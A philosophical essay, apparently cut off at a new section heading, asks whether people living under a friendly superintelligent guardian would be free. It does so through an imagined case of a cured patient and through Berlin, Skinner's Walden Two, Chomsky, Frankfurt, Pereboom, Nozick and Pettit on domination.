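# Human freedom and thought under a more intelligent artificial mind

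## What freedom can mean for people governed by a stronger mind

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A friendly AI is a superintelligence that is well disposed to humans and acts for their good. It is unclear whether people living under such a mind's care and power would be free. They might even be freer than people are now and think more flexibly. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about a human version of this problem, asking what, if anything, the subjects of a kind and capable despot lack.

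In an imagined case, Ruth is fifty-two and has had multiple sclerosis for eleven years. Her AI guardian, a friendly AI that is responsible for her welfare and has power over her affairs, finds a treatment that works. She walks again, returns to the tree nursery where she used to work, and starts learning Portuguese because she now has the energy. The guardian offers to pay for a year in Lisbon. It can also cancel her ticket, end her contract with the nursery or close her bank account at any moment, without giving a reason, and no court or office could reverse the decision. In six years it has done none of these things. Whether Ruth is free depends on what "free" means, and the word has at least five meanings.

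### Five meanings of freedom

*Felt freedom* is a person's sense of choosing freely, whether or not it is accurate. A spectator at a card trick draws the seven of clubs and is sure he could have taken any other card, although the magician made sure he would take the seven. People can also feel less free than they are. A fifteen-year-old with a bus pass, pocket money and lenient parents may feel caged by a ten o'clock curfew.

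A person's *range of options* is the worthwhile things she can actually do. When a strike stops the ferry, an islander cannot get to her sister's wedding. She can do less than before, though her values are still her own and nobody has become her master. Such a range is hard to measure. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) thought it depends on how many possibilities are open, how hard each is to carry out, how much each matters in the person's plan of life, how far other people's deliberate acts have opened or closed it, and what value her society puts on it. He did not expect an exact total, but he thought it reasonable to compare whole lives, and to judge the average Swede of his day much freer than the average Romanian.

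*Autonomy* is living by one's own values and decisions, without anyone else having planted or bypassed them. Suppose a man becomes a dentist because his mother falsely told him throughout his childhood that he had no ear for music. Every conservatory was open to him, and he feels that he chose dentistry freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom in the usual sense, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic.

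*Domination* is being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices, with no effective check on that power, whether or not the other ever uses it. An employee whose boss can dismiss her at will is dominated in this sense even if the boss is generous and has never dismissed anyone, and even if she has many options and firm values of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) treats slavery as the clearest instance, and the usual test case is a slaver who does not interfere with the people he enslaves.

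*Flexibility of thought* is the ability to conceive alternatives, take them seriously and revise one's beliefs and aims for reasons. A man who grew up above his parents' bakery may become a baker without ever thinking of another trade, though nobody hid the others from him. A prisoner with a good library and an argumentative cellmate may have a very flexible mind but almost no chance to act on what he thinks. John Stuart Mill expected independent minds to need liberty in order to grow. Berlin doubted this, drawing on Mill's critic James Stephen, because love of truth and fiery individualism have grown at least as often in severely disciplined communities, such as those of the Scottish Calvinists, as in more tolerant ones. Such independence is not quite flexibility, since an independent Calvinist could still refuse to reconsider his beliefs. But if Stephen was even partly right, we need evidence,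 not just definitions, to tell whether life under a stronger mind would make people's thinking more or less flexible.

### Where the five fit in Berlin's distinction

Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture distinguishes two senses of liberty. *Negative* liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. *Positive* liberty concerns the source of control, and a person has it to the extent that she is her own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a driver who takes a detour to reach a tobacconist before it shuts. There are no roadblocks and nobody is forcing her, so she has negative liberty. But she lacks positive liberty, because she is driving there out of an addiction to cigarettes, and the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about.

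The range of options is mainly a kind of negative freedom, but Berlin counted only obstacles that people put in the way. He thought it would be eccentric to call someone coerced because blindness prevents him from reading. By that rule, multiple sclerosis took no liberty from Ruth, and the cure gave her the strength to use liberty she already had. Other philosophers, including Amartya Sen, reject the distinction between being unfree and being unable, and for them Ruth became freer on the day she walked. Michael Garnett's *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition* lists options that a person can actually exercise among the goods called positive freedom, so philosophers may also classify the range of options as positive. The range of options as defined here covers what a person can in fact do, so the cure enlarges it.

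Autonomy is central to positive liberty. Flexibility of thought also belongs to positive liberty, because ignorance and fixed ideas are obstacles inside a person, and theorists of negative liberty have mostly looked at obstacles outside her. The philosopher John Christman connects autonomy with flexibility of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty, he holds that a person's desire is free in the positive sense, whatever the desire is for, if she formed it while aware of other reasonable options, those options were genuinely available, and she weighed them.

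Feeling free is not the same as being free in either sense. Berlin argued that if liberty were the ability to do what one wishes, then a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditioned his subjects out of their original wishes would have liberated them. They would feel free, but he would have created the opposite of political freedom.

Domination is the hardest of the five to classify. Berlin conceded that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of negative liberty, because it concerns how far the government interferes, not who governs. The question "By whom am I ruled?" belongs to positive liberty. Yet a person can be fully master of her inner life and still live at someone else's mercy. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers therefore treat the absence of domination as a third ideal, though critics reply that it is negative liberty with better safeguards.

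The positive sense carries the danger Berlin feared most, and a guardian of superhuman intelligence makes it more pressing. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described how people who wish for self-government can come to accept intrusive rulers. So long as my rulers are sympathetic to me or understand my interests, I stop minding how much of my life they pry into. The lecture traces this change in more detail, beginning with the division of a person into a higher, rational self and a lower self of impulse. The next step is to observe that some people are more rational than others and can see what the higher self of a less rational neighbour would want. Finally, the more rational people force the neighbour to do it and call the result her freedom.

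Human rulers who reasoned like this were often wrong about their subjects' interests, and that was reason enough to refuse them. Ruth's guardian may well be right about hers, but Berlin's objection applies even then. He granted that coercion may benefit a person, and may even widen her liberty, but denied that this stops it from being coercion. If the guardian cancels Ruth's year in Lisbon because it correctly predicts that she would be lonely there, it has still stopped her from going.

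### Four ways to control a person

Cancelling a ticket is the crudest thing the guardian could do. Controlling a person means shaping what she does, which can be done in four ways: intervening, standing ready to intervene, arranging her options or forming her wants.

Intervening narrows a person's options, and it usually makes the person feel less free too, because they notice it. But some interventions give people more options, as when police stop a gang from charging tolls on a public road. By Berlin's strict definition, even these interventions restrain somebody and have to be justified by what they protect.

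When the guardian is ready to interfere but doesn't, Ruth's days look the same as they would if it had no such power. She is still dominated, and the power can affect her even if the guardian never uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes an employee who has seen her boss fire others and does whatever he says, although he has never threatened her. A standing threat can also rule out combinations of actions while leaving each one open. Ruth can go to Lisbon, and she can campaign against the guardian's powers, but perhaps she cannot count on doing both. Some people already work under a similar power. The same entry cites Yanis Varoufakis's account of warehouses and delivery firms where algorithms set the workload and can cut workers' hours or end their jobs, typically with no way for workers to contest the decision.

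Arranging someone's options is a less noticeable form of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Pettit's examples of how one person can interfere with another's option of riding a bicycle. He can wreck the bicycle, which removes the option, or slash a tyre, which replaces it with the worse option of riding after a repair. He can also tell a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles, which misrepresents the option without changing it. Ruth's guardian might show her three pleasant cities for her year abroad and leave out Lisbon. In an undated essay for the University of Cambridge, the philosophers Price and Vold worry that superhuman machines might fence people in so skilfully that nobody would notice, and they ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

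Such arranging narrows the range of options, but it especially limits flexibility of thought, since Ruth cannot seriously consider an alternative that is never presented to her. Condemning all of it would be too strict. A librarian puts some books at eye level, and a doctor mentions the most likely treatments first. Whether the arranging is acceptable depends on whether Ruth can find out what the guardian left off the list and ask for it.

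The last way is to shape what the person wants. Over several years the guardian might praise Ruth's gardening, let the talk of Portugal lapse and introduce her to friends who never travel, until she no longer wants to go. She could still buy the ticket and feels as free as ever, but her autonomy has suffered. People's wants can also shrink to fit what is available, without anyone persuading them and without their choosing the change; philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Berlin compared deliberately giving up wants that can't be satisfied, as he thought Stoics and ascetics did, to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Every upbringing shapes wants, so it is hard to say which influences leave a person's values her own, and theories of autonomy disagree about it.

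Ruth's report that she feels free is therefore weak evidence that she is free. Open intervention would probably change her report, but she could sincerely keep saying she feels free while the other three kinds of control were all operating at full strength.

### How a stronger mind could make people freer

Ruth may still be better off with her guardian. Disease, poverty, drudgery, ignorance and violence by other people limit what people can do now, and a mind that could remove them would let people do much more. Berlin refused to call illness a loss of liberty, but he argued that offering political rights to people who are half-naked, illiterate and diseased mocks their condition, because they need medicine or education before they can make use of more freedom.

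The argument holds for poverty even if only human interference counts as a limit on freedom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty points out, the shopkeeper or the police will probably stop a person without money who tries to carry a jacket out of a shop. Money is largely a measure of how often other people will interfere. An income from the guardian would also let Ruth refuse a bad employer. Nineteenth-century labour radicals complained that a worker without land or tools could choose his master but needed one to eat, and a guaranteed living would remove that compulsion. Relief from drudgery would give people more time for things they value more.

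Someone who learns that a treatment, a trade or another way of life exists has a new option to weigh. If a patient teacher also explains the reasons for and against it, that person may get better at weighing the next one. This is the best reason to hope that people would think more flexibly under a stronger mind, but it assumes that mind would teach them to weigh the reasons and not just tell them what to conclude.

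Ending violence requires force against the violent. "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows", Berlin wrote, and a guardian that protected the weak would have to restrain the strong. Price and Vold accept this. They see the loss of the freedom to keep slaves or put children to work in factories as progress, and they think that machines that were ethically as well as cognitively superhuman might guide people to a much better world. But they question what life in that world would be like if people had handed over their autonomy to get there.

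The case is strongest for the range of options, which would grow under every heading on the list. It also holds for flexibility of thought, to the extent that ignorance was limiting it. People would probably feel freer too, although they get used to improvements. The case holds only partly for autonomy. People whose values had been determined by fear or deprivation could gain some, but a guardian able to remove those pressures is also well placed to apply new ones.

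The effect on domination is mixed. Ruth would have less to fear from employers, creditors and violent neighbours, but she would still be exposed to the guardian's power. That exposure might well deepen, since power over a person grows with control of things she can get nowhere else. If her treatment was a single injection, the guardian's hold on her health ended once she received it, but if she needs a monthly dose that only the guardian can make, each good year gives her more to lose by quarrelling with it.

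Ruth's story so far shows that she can do far more than she could before and that the guardian can overrule her with no check, but it doesn't show how she came by her present wishes. Answering five questions, one for each meaning of freedom, would supply the rest of what we need to know. The same questions apply to people who live or work with machines today.

1. *Does the person feel free?* Asking her is the way to find out, and her answer covers nothing beyond the feeling.
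2. *What can she do?* This calls for a look at the worthwhile things within her reach, including those that she has never tried.
3. *Are her values her own?* Her present opinions cannot settle this; one needs the history of how she came to hold them.
4. *Can anyone override her unchecked?* Years of good behaviour are no answer, because the question is about the power and whether she has any means of contestation, that is, of challenging a decision and having it changed.
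5. *Can she think of alternatives and act on them?* The test is whether she can come up with an option that the guardian did not suggest, give it a fair hearing, and change course if the reasons favour it.

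## Skinner's Walden Two, where people are controlled and feel free

Ruth's guardian might shape her wants so gradually that she would go on feeling as free as ever. In *Walden Two* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a community that lives this way happily. About a thousand people farm, cook and make music. They work about four hours a day and rarely quarrel. The founder, T. E. Frazier, guides a small group of visitors that includes Burris, a psychologist who narrates the story, and Castle, a philosopher who objects to nearly everything.

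Six Planners, including Frazier, run Walden Two. A Planner serves for ten years at most, and the Planners choose each new colleague from names put forward by the Managers, who run the dairy, the nursery and the other departments. Ordinary members have no vote, and Frazier says they don't want one. A member who dislikes a rule may look at the evidence behind it, argue with the Managers and appeal to the Planners, but another rule forbids her to argue about it with other members. So she can contest the rule, but only before the people who made it and without looking for allies.

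Frazier does not think a democracy would protect the members of his community better. In a passage that Education Week reprinted as *Walden Two* (1990), he complains that democracy enforces the majority's will and has no check against despotism. That complaint applies at least as well to his own community. In lines quoted in Time's *Skinner's Utopia* (1971), he also admits that the only idea he has had in his life is to have his own way, and that in his early experiments this was a selfish desire to dominate.

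### How the children learn to wait

Frazier and another Planner, Simmons, wrote a code of conduct and then looked for ways to make people want to keep it. They searched Plato, the New Testament, Machiavelli and Freud for techniques of self-control, which they teach to children in small steps, as a doctor might build immunity with small doses. The training ends by age six.

At three or four, each child gets a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show. Children who haven't licked theirs may eat it later in the day. The adults ask the children to notice how they feel while looking at the lollipops. They then hide the lollipops and start a game, and afterwards ask whether the waiting became easier. When the adults repeat the exercise a day or so later, the children run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In a harder version, the children wear the lollipops round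 their necks for a few hours and practise ignoring them.

In another lesson, a group of children come home tired and hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they may joke or sing, but at a later stage they must stand in silence. Later still, somebody tosses a coin, and half the children sit down to eat while the other half stand for five minutes more. Other lessons use increasingly painful shocks, or cocoa with less and less sugar in it. The teachers never punish, and if a child hasn't picked up the technique, they go back a little.

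Castle calls all this "sadistic tyranny". Frazier answers that children ordinarily suffer worse pain at random, which makes a few brave and leaves many others frightened for life, whereas his method works for every child. That is a good answer to the charge of cruelty if the method does work, but Burris suspects that Frazier has not tested most of it and is relying on faith.

The training should strengthen autonomy in one respect, since people who cannot resist an impulse do not govern themselves. But the soup lesson also seems to keep the children from resenting the adults who made the rule. Frazier reports that those who lose the toss are seldom angry with the winners and that, if they resent anything, they resent luck. Late in the programme the children also learn to love their enemies, a technique that Frazier says may not win oppressed people their freedom back but spares them the misery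 of constant rage. If the Planners ever became bad rulers, they would already have trained their subjects out of much of the anger that makes people rebel.

The effect on flexibility of thought is mixed too. The Planners treat every practice as an experiment and revise it when the results are poor. Members get less practice at this kind of thinking. They read history only for entertainment, and Frazier says they don't enjoy debate. Mrs Nash, who works in the nursery and was twelve when the community began, cannot understand Castle when he asks whether children who miss a picnic feel jealous. Frazier takes her puzzlement as proof of success. She is probably less unhappy as a result, but she also has trouble imagining how other people might feel.

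### Why reward provokes no revolt

Skinner explained behaviour by its consequences. If food follows something a hungry animal does, the animal is more likely to do it again, and Skinner called the food a positive reinforcer. An animal or a person will also repeat an action that ends or avoids something unpleasant, such as a whipping, and Skinner called the unpleasant thing aversive. Aversive control works, but people try to escape from whoever uses it, or they fight back. Someone who works for a reward has nothing to escape from. Skinner has Frazier say that under a system of rewards people "nevertheless feel free", and there is "no restraint and no revolt". The Planners shape people's motives and wishes, and the behaviour follows.

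Frazier tells Castle that Walden Two is the freest place on earth and that freedom does not exist. He calls it free because nobody there uses force, and he denies that freedom exists because everything people do has causes. Castle says he would rather throw a science of behaviour into the ocean than use it. Frazier replies that this would only leave control to the salesmen, demagogues, priests and bullies who already practise it.

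The reply is somewhat persuasive in Ruth's case too, since advertisers and relatives would still influence her wants if her guardian stopped. But a child in Walden Two grows up under a single plan, while most people live among many conflicting influences and can play one off against another.

Skinner later wrote more warily about the feeling of freedom than the hero of *Walden Two* had spoken. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) argued that centuries of writing about liberty had taught people to resist tyrants, priests and domineering parents who control by threat, but offered little help against control by reward because the writers had identified freedom with a feeling. Wages can get as much work out of people as the whip did. A state lottery raises money without the resentment that a tax would cause. Prisoners who volunteer for dangerous drug trials in return for shorter sentences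 act willingly, but the state imposed the sentences it offers to shorten. Skinner quotes the advice to teachers in Rousseau's *Emile*: "There is no subjugation so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom." In a passage from his later book *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page for the book, he wrote that people feel free when they act for rewards but are mistaken in believing that they are free.

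Skinner considers the happy slave a serious problem because the slave's condition is exploitative and will eventually hurt the slave, even if it doesn't yet. He can condemn the lottery or the drug trial for the same reason, but he has no objection to a system of rewards that never does harm. Frazier claims to have built such a system, and a friendly AI might really be able to build one. Skinner did see that kind people can still misuse power, and he wanted those who design a culture to live in it themselves. Frazier eats in the same dining rooms as everyone else, but a superintelligence would not have to live under the arrangements it made for people.

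### Rogers and Chomsky against Skinner

Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist who tried to avoid directing his clients, debated Skinner in Chicago in September 1956. *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956). According to Dooley, in *Kuhn and Psychology*, both men assumed that psychologists could control behaviour but disagreed about whether they should. Skinner held that persuasion, like coercion, is a technique of control, and that people approve of it because it is weak or inconspicuous enough to preserve an illusion of choice.

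Rogers replied that scientists always work towards purposes that somebody has already chosen, and that they cannot test those purposes scientifically. Frazier could learn by experiment how to raise children without jealousy, but no experiment showed him that he should. Rogers also said that in his clinical work, clients became submissive and rigid when therapists controlled them, and more creative and flexible when therapists declined to. If that is right, even skilful and well-meant control could make people think less flexibly. But the evidence comes from adults who had gone into therapy, and the therapists who judged the results had their own view of what a healthy person is like. Skinner answered that a therapist who gives up control merely passes it to other parts of the client's world.

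In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) attacked the whole programme and denied that persuasion is a form of control in Skinner's sense. An argument persuades a rational person because its conclusion follows from its premises. If the speaker shuffled the steps, or replaced some of them with descriptions of pleasant things, the argument would lose its force, though it would contain just as many rewards. This gives a way to tell some influences from others. If Ruth's guardian gives her reasons for staying at the nursery, she might find a gap in them and go to Lisbon. If it instead praises her gardening until she stops thinking about Portugal, she has no argument to check for gaps.

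Chomsky also denied that control by reward leaves people free. He imagined a society that punishes nobody for speaking but gives good jobs only to people who say what its designers approve of. Skinner objected chiefly to punishment, which this society doesn't use. Chomsky's more notorious example is a concentration camp so well run that the threat of the ovens keeps everyone obedient and no punishment is needed. That example is unfair to Skinner, who counted life under a threat as aversive control. The jobs example is harder to answer, because withholding rewards can limit a person's options as surely as a fine can.

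Some of the objections to Skinner would no longer apply if the planner were a superintelligence. Chomsky thought that Skinner had no working technology of behaviour, and Stillman, in *The Limits of Behaviorism*, argued that Skinner's planners could easily misperceive the world. A much more intelligent mind might have the technology and make fewer mistakes. Chomsky's distinction between giving people reasons and arranging their rewards would then matter more, because the mind would be better at both.

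### What a contented member might lack

Frazier's community is ten years old, so no adult in the novel has been through the whole training. Suppose it lasts, and Nora, who was born there, is now thirty. She keeps bees and plays the viola in a quartet. When she feels slightly envious of the first violinist, she lets the feeling pass, and she is glad to be someone who can. She has never wanted to live anywhere else.

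Nora is autonomous by one of the most influential accounts. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to be moved by this craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he does not act freely, because he acts on a desire that he does not want to be moved by. A person has free will in Frankfurt's sense when the desires that move her are the ones she wants to be moved by. Nora meets this condition more fully than most people do. The lollipop lesson closely matches it, since the child wants to lick the lollipop, wants not to act on that desire, and learns how to resist it.

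But Nora's second thoughts come from the same training as her first ones. The Planners taught her both to resist envy and to approve of people who resist it. In later writing, Frankfurt accepted the implication that if a person identifies with the desires she acts on, it does not matter how she came to identify with them.

Other philosophers think it does matter how a person came to have their desires. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) retells a case from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious and is thriving in her own way, until a dean hypnotises her and gives her Ann's values. The two women now have the same desires and endorse them equally, yet Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not. Frankfurt's test cannot distinguish them because it covers only what they are like now.

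In his historical account, published in 1991, John Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the way she came to have a desire if she had paid attention to the process. Her judgement counts only if she is minimally rational, is not deceiving herself, and is free of influences that would prevent her from reflecting properly. Nora might well pass. Nobody hid the soup lessons from her, and she may look back on them as worthwhile training. Her capacity to reflect is more doubtful. She learned early to let resentment go, she has read history only for amusement, and she has never heard a fellow member argue against the code. Her approval would be better evidence if she had grown up among people who disagreed about how to live.

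On Bales's reading, Mele uses a different test, under which an influence is illegitimate when it compels someone to adopt a desire, and a desire planted at a being's creation is compelled if she cannot in practice shed it. People are probably born with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they can still be autonomous because they later acquire many others that they can revise. Nora's autonomy therefore depends a good deal on how much of her outlook she could change if she tried. The Planners set out to make such change unlikely, but she might still be able to do it.

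Bales himself writes about AI systems that people might design to enjoy serving them. He thinks that creating such systems would impair their autonomy, even if they matter morally, are joyful and are free to leave. One reason is that all their desires would be derivative. A system would want to vacuum, for example, only because some human wants a clean room. The other reason is that the makers would have directed the systems' agency toward their own ends. Bales suspects, however, that a maker can preserve a created being's autonomy by choosing goals with its flourishing in mind and leaving it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing.

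By that standard Nora is much better off than a willing servant. Her love of the viola does not depend on what Frazier wants, and Frazier cares how her life goes. But he says the code began from the question of what behaviour is best "so far as the group is concerned". Her training serves the smooth running of Walden Two as well as her own good, and as long as she is content she has no easy way to find out where the two differ.

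### If someone else made you want it

Everyone's wants have causes, and no child chooses her parents' language or religion. If Nora is unfree because other people formed her, it may follow that nobody is free. Philosophers of free will have argued this point forcefully, some of them using Walden Two.

Robert Kane (1996), in *The Significance of Free Will*, distinguishes control that frustrates people's wishes, as a jailer's does, from control that shapes those wishes. The Planners of Walden Two use the second kind and constrain nobody. Members can have and do whatever they want because they have learned to want only what they can have and do. Kane thinks they have every ordinary freedom of action but lack a deeper one, that of being an ultimate source of their own aims. On his view, a person has this deeper freedom only if prior causes did not settle some of the choices that formed her character.

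In his four-case argument, set out in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later revised, Derk Pereboom tries to show that ordinary upbringing is no better than manipulation if causes determine everything people do. In every case, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum always acts on a desire he endorses and is always able to respond to reasons.

1. *The button.* Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he thinks the matter over, they press a button that makes him reason selfishly, and his reasoning leads him to kill.
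2. *The programme.* The neuroscientists do nothing on the day. They programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this is one of those times.
3. *The upbringing.* Nobody has touched Plum's brain. His household and community trained him to reason selfishly, and they finished before he was old enough to prevent or alter it.
4. *The ordinary world.* Plum had a normal childhood, but the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including his selfish reasoning and the killing.

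Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum does not deserve blame when the scientists press the button. It is hard to see why he would deserve it if they had done their work thirty years earlier, or had used strict training instead of electronics. Pereboom argues that if Plum is blameless after such training, he is also blameless in the ordinary world, because in each case causes beyond his control determined what he did. Anyone who blames the ordinary Plum has to identify a difference between two neighbouring cases that justifies the blame.

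In *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Michael McKenna (2008) declines to look for a relevant difference between the manipulated Plum and an ordinary person. He starts with an ordinary person whose actions have sufficient causes. It isn't obvious that such a person can never be free or responsible, since that is the question in dispute. If the cases are alike in every way that matters, then it isn't obvious that Plum lacks freedom after the upbringing, the programme or even the button. McKenna adds that readers easily picture the manipulated Plum as a puppet and forget that, as Pereboom describes him, he deliberates, has values and can respond to reasons as fully as anyone. Pereboom answers that a reader who begins undecided about the ordinary case should let the clearer case of the button guide her. People can reason from either case to the other, and their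 starting intuitions largely decide which direction they take.

Nora's childhood resembles the upbringing in Pereboom's series, except that her community trained her to be kind. If Pereboom is right, she does not deserve praise for her kindness, but neither does anyone else in a world where causes determine all actions, so Walden Two is no special threat. If McKenna is right, she may act freely even though others designed her character.

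Both of them are writing about what people deserve, which leaves much of the question about autonomy open. Someone can hold the manipulated Plum responsible and still think that the neuroscientists wronged him. The cases also differ in a way that matters for politics, even if it doesn't matter for blame. After her upbringing ends, a person can meet new people and change her mind, whereas scientists who still have the button can change it back. Nora's formal training ended when she was six, but the Planners went on arranging the world around her. A guardian that kept adjusting Ruth's wants would be even more like the scientists than the Planners are.

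### Wanting only what you can have

Stoic philosophers recommended something like Frazier's programme, except that each person carries it out on himself. Epictetus, a former slave, taught that our judgements, desires and aversions are up to us, while our bodies, property, reputations and offices are not. On his view, anyone who can give or withhold what we want, or inflict what we fear, is our master, so a senator who longs for the emperor's favour is a slave. We can free ourselves from every master by wanting and fearing only what is up to us, even if we are legally slaves.

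The source of power described in this reasoning is real. Ruth's guardian has a hold over her because she wants the medicine that only it can make. If she stopped caring whether she could walk, the guardian would lose that hold. But she would give up a great deal to escape it, and the guardian could still withhold the medicine.

Berlin's objection to the tyrant who conditions away his subjects' wishes applies to the Stoic remedy too. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he therefore measured liberty by the choices open to a person, including those she does not want to make. A Stoic slave may have serenity and a mind that his owner cannot reach, and Berlin did not despise either. But this inner freedom differs from the liberty that an oppressor takes away, which the slave still lacks.

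*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) explains why the Stoic may nonetheless be more autonomous than someone who has merely given up. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, without noticing that the change of mind relieves its frustration. Elster contrasts this adaptive preference with character planning, in which a person sees that she can't have everything she wants and tries to cultivate wants she can satisfy. A man rejected by every medical school may find himself believing that doctors are frauds, or he may work at learning to love nursing. Elster thought that adaptation tends to make people value unavailable options less, while planning tends to make them value available options more.

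Epictetus planned his own character, but Nora's case is harder to classify. Her wants fit what Walden Two provides, and she did not choose to have them fit, so they are adaptive preferences in a broad sense. But the Planners planned that fit. Elster distinguished manipulation from sour grapes because a manipulator adjusts someone else's mind for his own purposes, while the fox's mind adjusts itself for its own relief.

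Sour grapes and planted wants call for different remedies. Elster reasoned that if someone wants to do a thing and is also free not to do it, necessity cannot have produced the want. More options therefore help with sour grapes. If a medical school offers the man a place, he may discover that he never despised doctors. More options help less with planted wants. Nora might be free to leave Walden Two with money in her pocket, and she would still stay, because the Planners long ago made sure that she would want to. She would need to know how her wants arose and spend time among people who live differently. Even then she might decide to stay, but her decision would deserve more weight than it does now. The same holds for other contented people, such as drivers who like working for an algorithm that steers them with bonuses.

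### Would people settle for the feeling?

A thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) seems to show that this would trouble most people even if they were happy and felt free. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out for a few minutes to choose the next two years of experiences. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things and not merely experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that no one manufactured. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly wants to steer his own life and not merely believe that he does.

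Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, suspected that people refuse the machine because it would disrupt the lives they already have. To test this, he asked students to imagine being told that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could either stay connected or return to their real lives. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, while those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly.

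If people valued contact with reality above everything, nearly all of them should have left the machine, even for prison. If they cared only about pleasant experiences, it is strange that half of them would turn down a life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many people prefer whatever life they are used to, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. The samples were small, though, and staying in the machine also meant keeping one's apparent family and friends, so some students may have stayed because they were attached to them.

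Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias towards the familiar option. When he gave people a version of Nozick's original choice, 84 per cent refused to connect, some for reasons that had little to do with the value of reality, such as a fear that the machine would break down. He then asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine, so that neither option was the familiar one, and 55 per cent chose the machine. People may be readier to choose comfort for a stranger than for themselves, so this result does not settle what they want from their own lives. But the near-unanimous refusal that Nozick expected depends heavily on how the question is put.

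The surveys still count against the idea that the feeling is all that matters to people. Even when the preference for the familiar was reduced, 45 per cent chose reality for someone whose life would have been more pleasant without it. The surveys also suggest that a contented population's wish to stay as it is is weak evidence. Students wanted to keep a life they had just learned was an illusion, and Nora has far better reasons to want to keep hers.

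Nora's life is no illusion either. The soup is hot, the bees are real, and when the quartet plays well, she has helped to make the music. She really does things, as Nozick thought people want to, and she is in fact brave and kind. But she may be wrong about how far her aims are her own, and neither De Brigard nor Weijers asked about that. A closer test would offer people a life of real friends and real achievements in which someone else had chosen, before they were six, what they would care about. It would have to ask people who grew up outside Walden Two as well as its members, because the Planners have already shaped how the members would answer.

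## Whether a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

Suppose that Ruth's guardian leaves her wants alone. It never tries to make her forget Lisbon, and it has not overruled her once in the six years since her cure. It could still overrule her tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. Philip Pettit and other republicans (named after the Roman republic, not a modern party) think this power makes her unfree even if the guardian never uses it. Some of their critics think the power matters only to the extent that the guardian is likely to use it. Both sides would usually agree that a human master's slaves are unfree, because no human master is so kind that his slaves can count on him. A friendly superintelligence might be that kind, so the two sides could disagree about whether Ruth is free.

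### What Pettit means by domination

In Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts credible threats as interference, along with the kinds of tampering in his bicycle examples. He also holds that a party must know about its power in order to dominate anyone with it, though the dominated person need not know. If the guardian had worked in secret and Ruth learned of it at seventy, she would be right to conclude that she had been less free than she thought.

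The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. The list varies from one society to another. Ruth has reason to complain if somebody can stop her from moving to Portugal, but not if they can merely always take the last seat in a café before she gets there.

In Pettit's definition, power can be arbitrary even when its owner uses it for good reasons, though the word can suggest otherwise. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if an agent could choose it at pleasure, without having to take account of the interests or opinions of the people affected. He later preferred the word "uncontrolled", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and in the 2026 paper he explains "arbitrary" as meaning roughly "unchecked". A judge can send a defendant to prison, but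 statutes limit the sentence and a higher court can reverse it. Ruth's guardian may make wiser decisions than any judge and explain every one of them, but its power is still arbitrary because she can do nothing if an explanation doesn't convince her.

Republicans disagree about what kind of check is enough. Frank Lovett once argued that public and reliably enforced rules end domination even if the people living under them had no say in making them. He accepted the awkward result that apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed its rules. On that view, a guardian with a published rulebook would not dominate Ruth if something other than its own goodwill made it follow the rules. Pettit also wants the people subject to a power to share in controlling it.

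Philip Pettit suggests that people have enough protection, even if it is incomplete, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer because of it. He calls this the eyeball test. A tenant may be much poorer than her landlord and still pass, if the law stops him from evicting her for speaking her mind. Because the test depends on reasons rather than feelings, a timid citizen can pass it even if he cringes before people who cannot interfere with him. The members of Walden Two could probably look a Planner in the eye comfortably, but they would fail the test because they have no control over the Planners.

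### Sparrow's argument against even a friendly AI

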